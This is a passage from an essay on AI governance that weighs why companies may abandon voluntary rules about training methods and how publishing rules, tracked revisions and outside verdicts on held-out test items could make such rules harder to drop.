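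A company should usually find it easier to keep a rule about training methods than a rule about pausing development. A pause could make it lose its place in the market, while rejecting a fine-tuning method means giving up only the improvement it would have brought. The larger that improvement, the greater the temptation to break the rule. If a pretraining method saved 20% of the compute on a very large run but missed a safety limit by half a point, it would be hard to reject, especially if competitors were already using it.

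The pledge was public, so outsiders could see that Anthropic had removed it and ask why. Anthropic released three further versions by the end of May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. A company could publish its rules about methods, and any changes to them, in the same way. If a rule is kept only in an internal repository, managers can drop it without anyone outside knowing it existed.

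Outside pressure can make a voluntary rule harder to abandon. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws probably won't have much effect on a choice between two fine-tuning methods. For that kind of choice, a company could give an outside organisation the held-out items and the right to publish the verdict. The company could still ignore the verdict, but outsiders would know.
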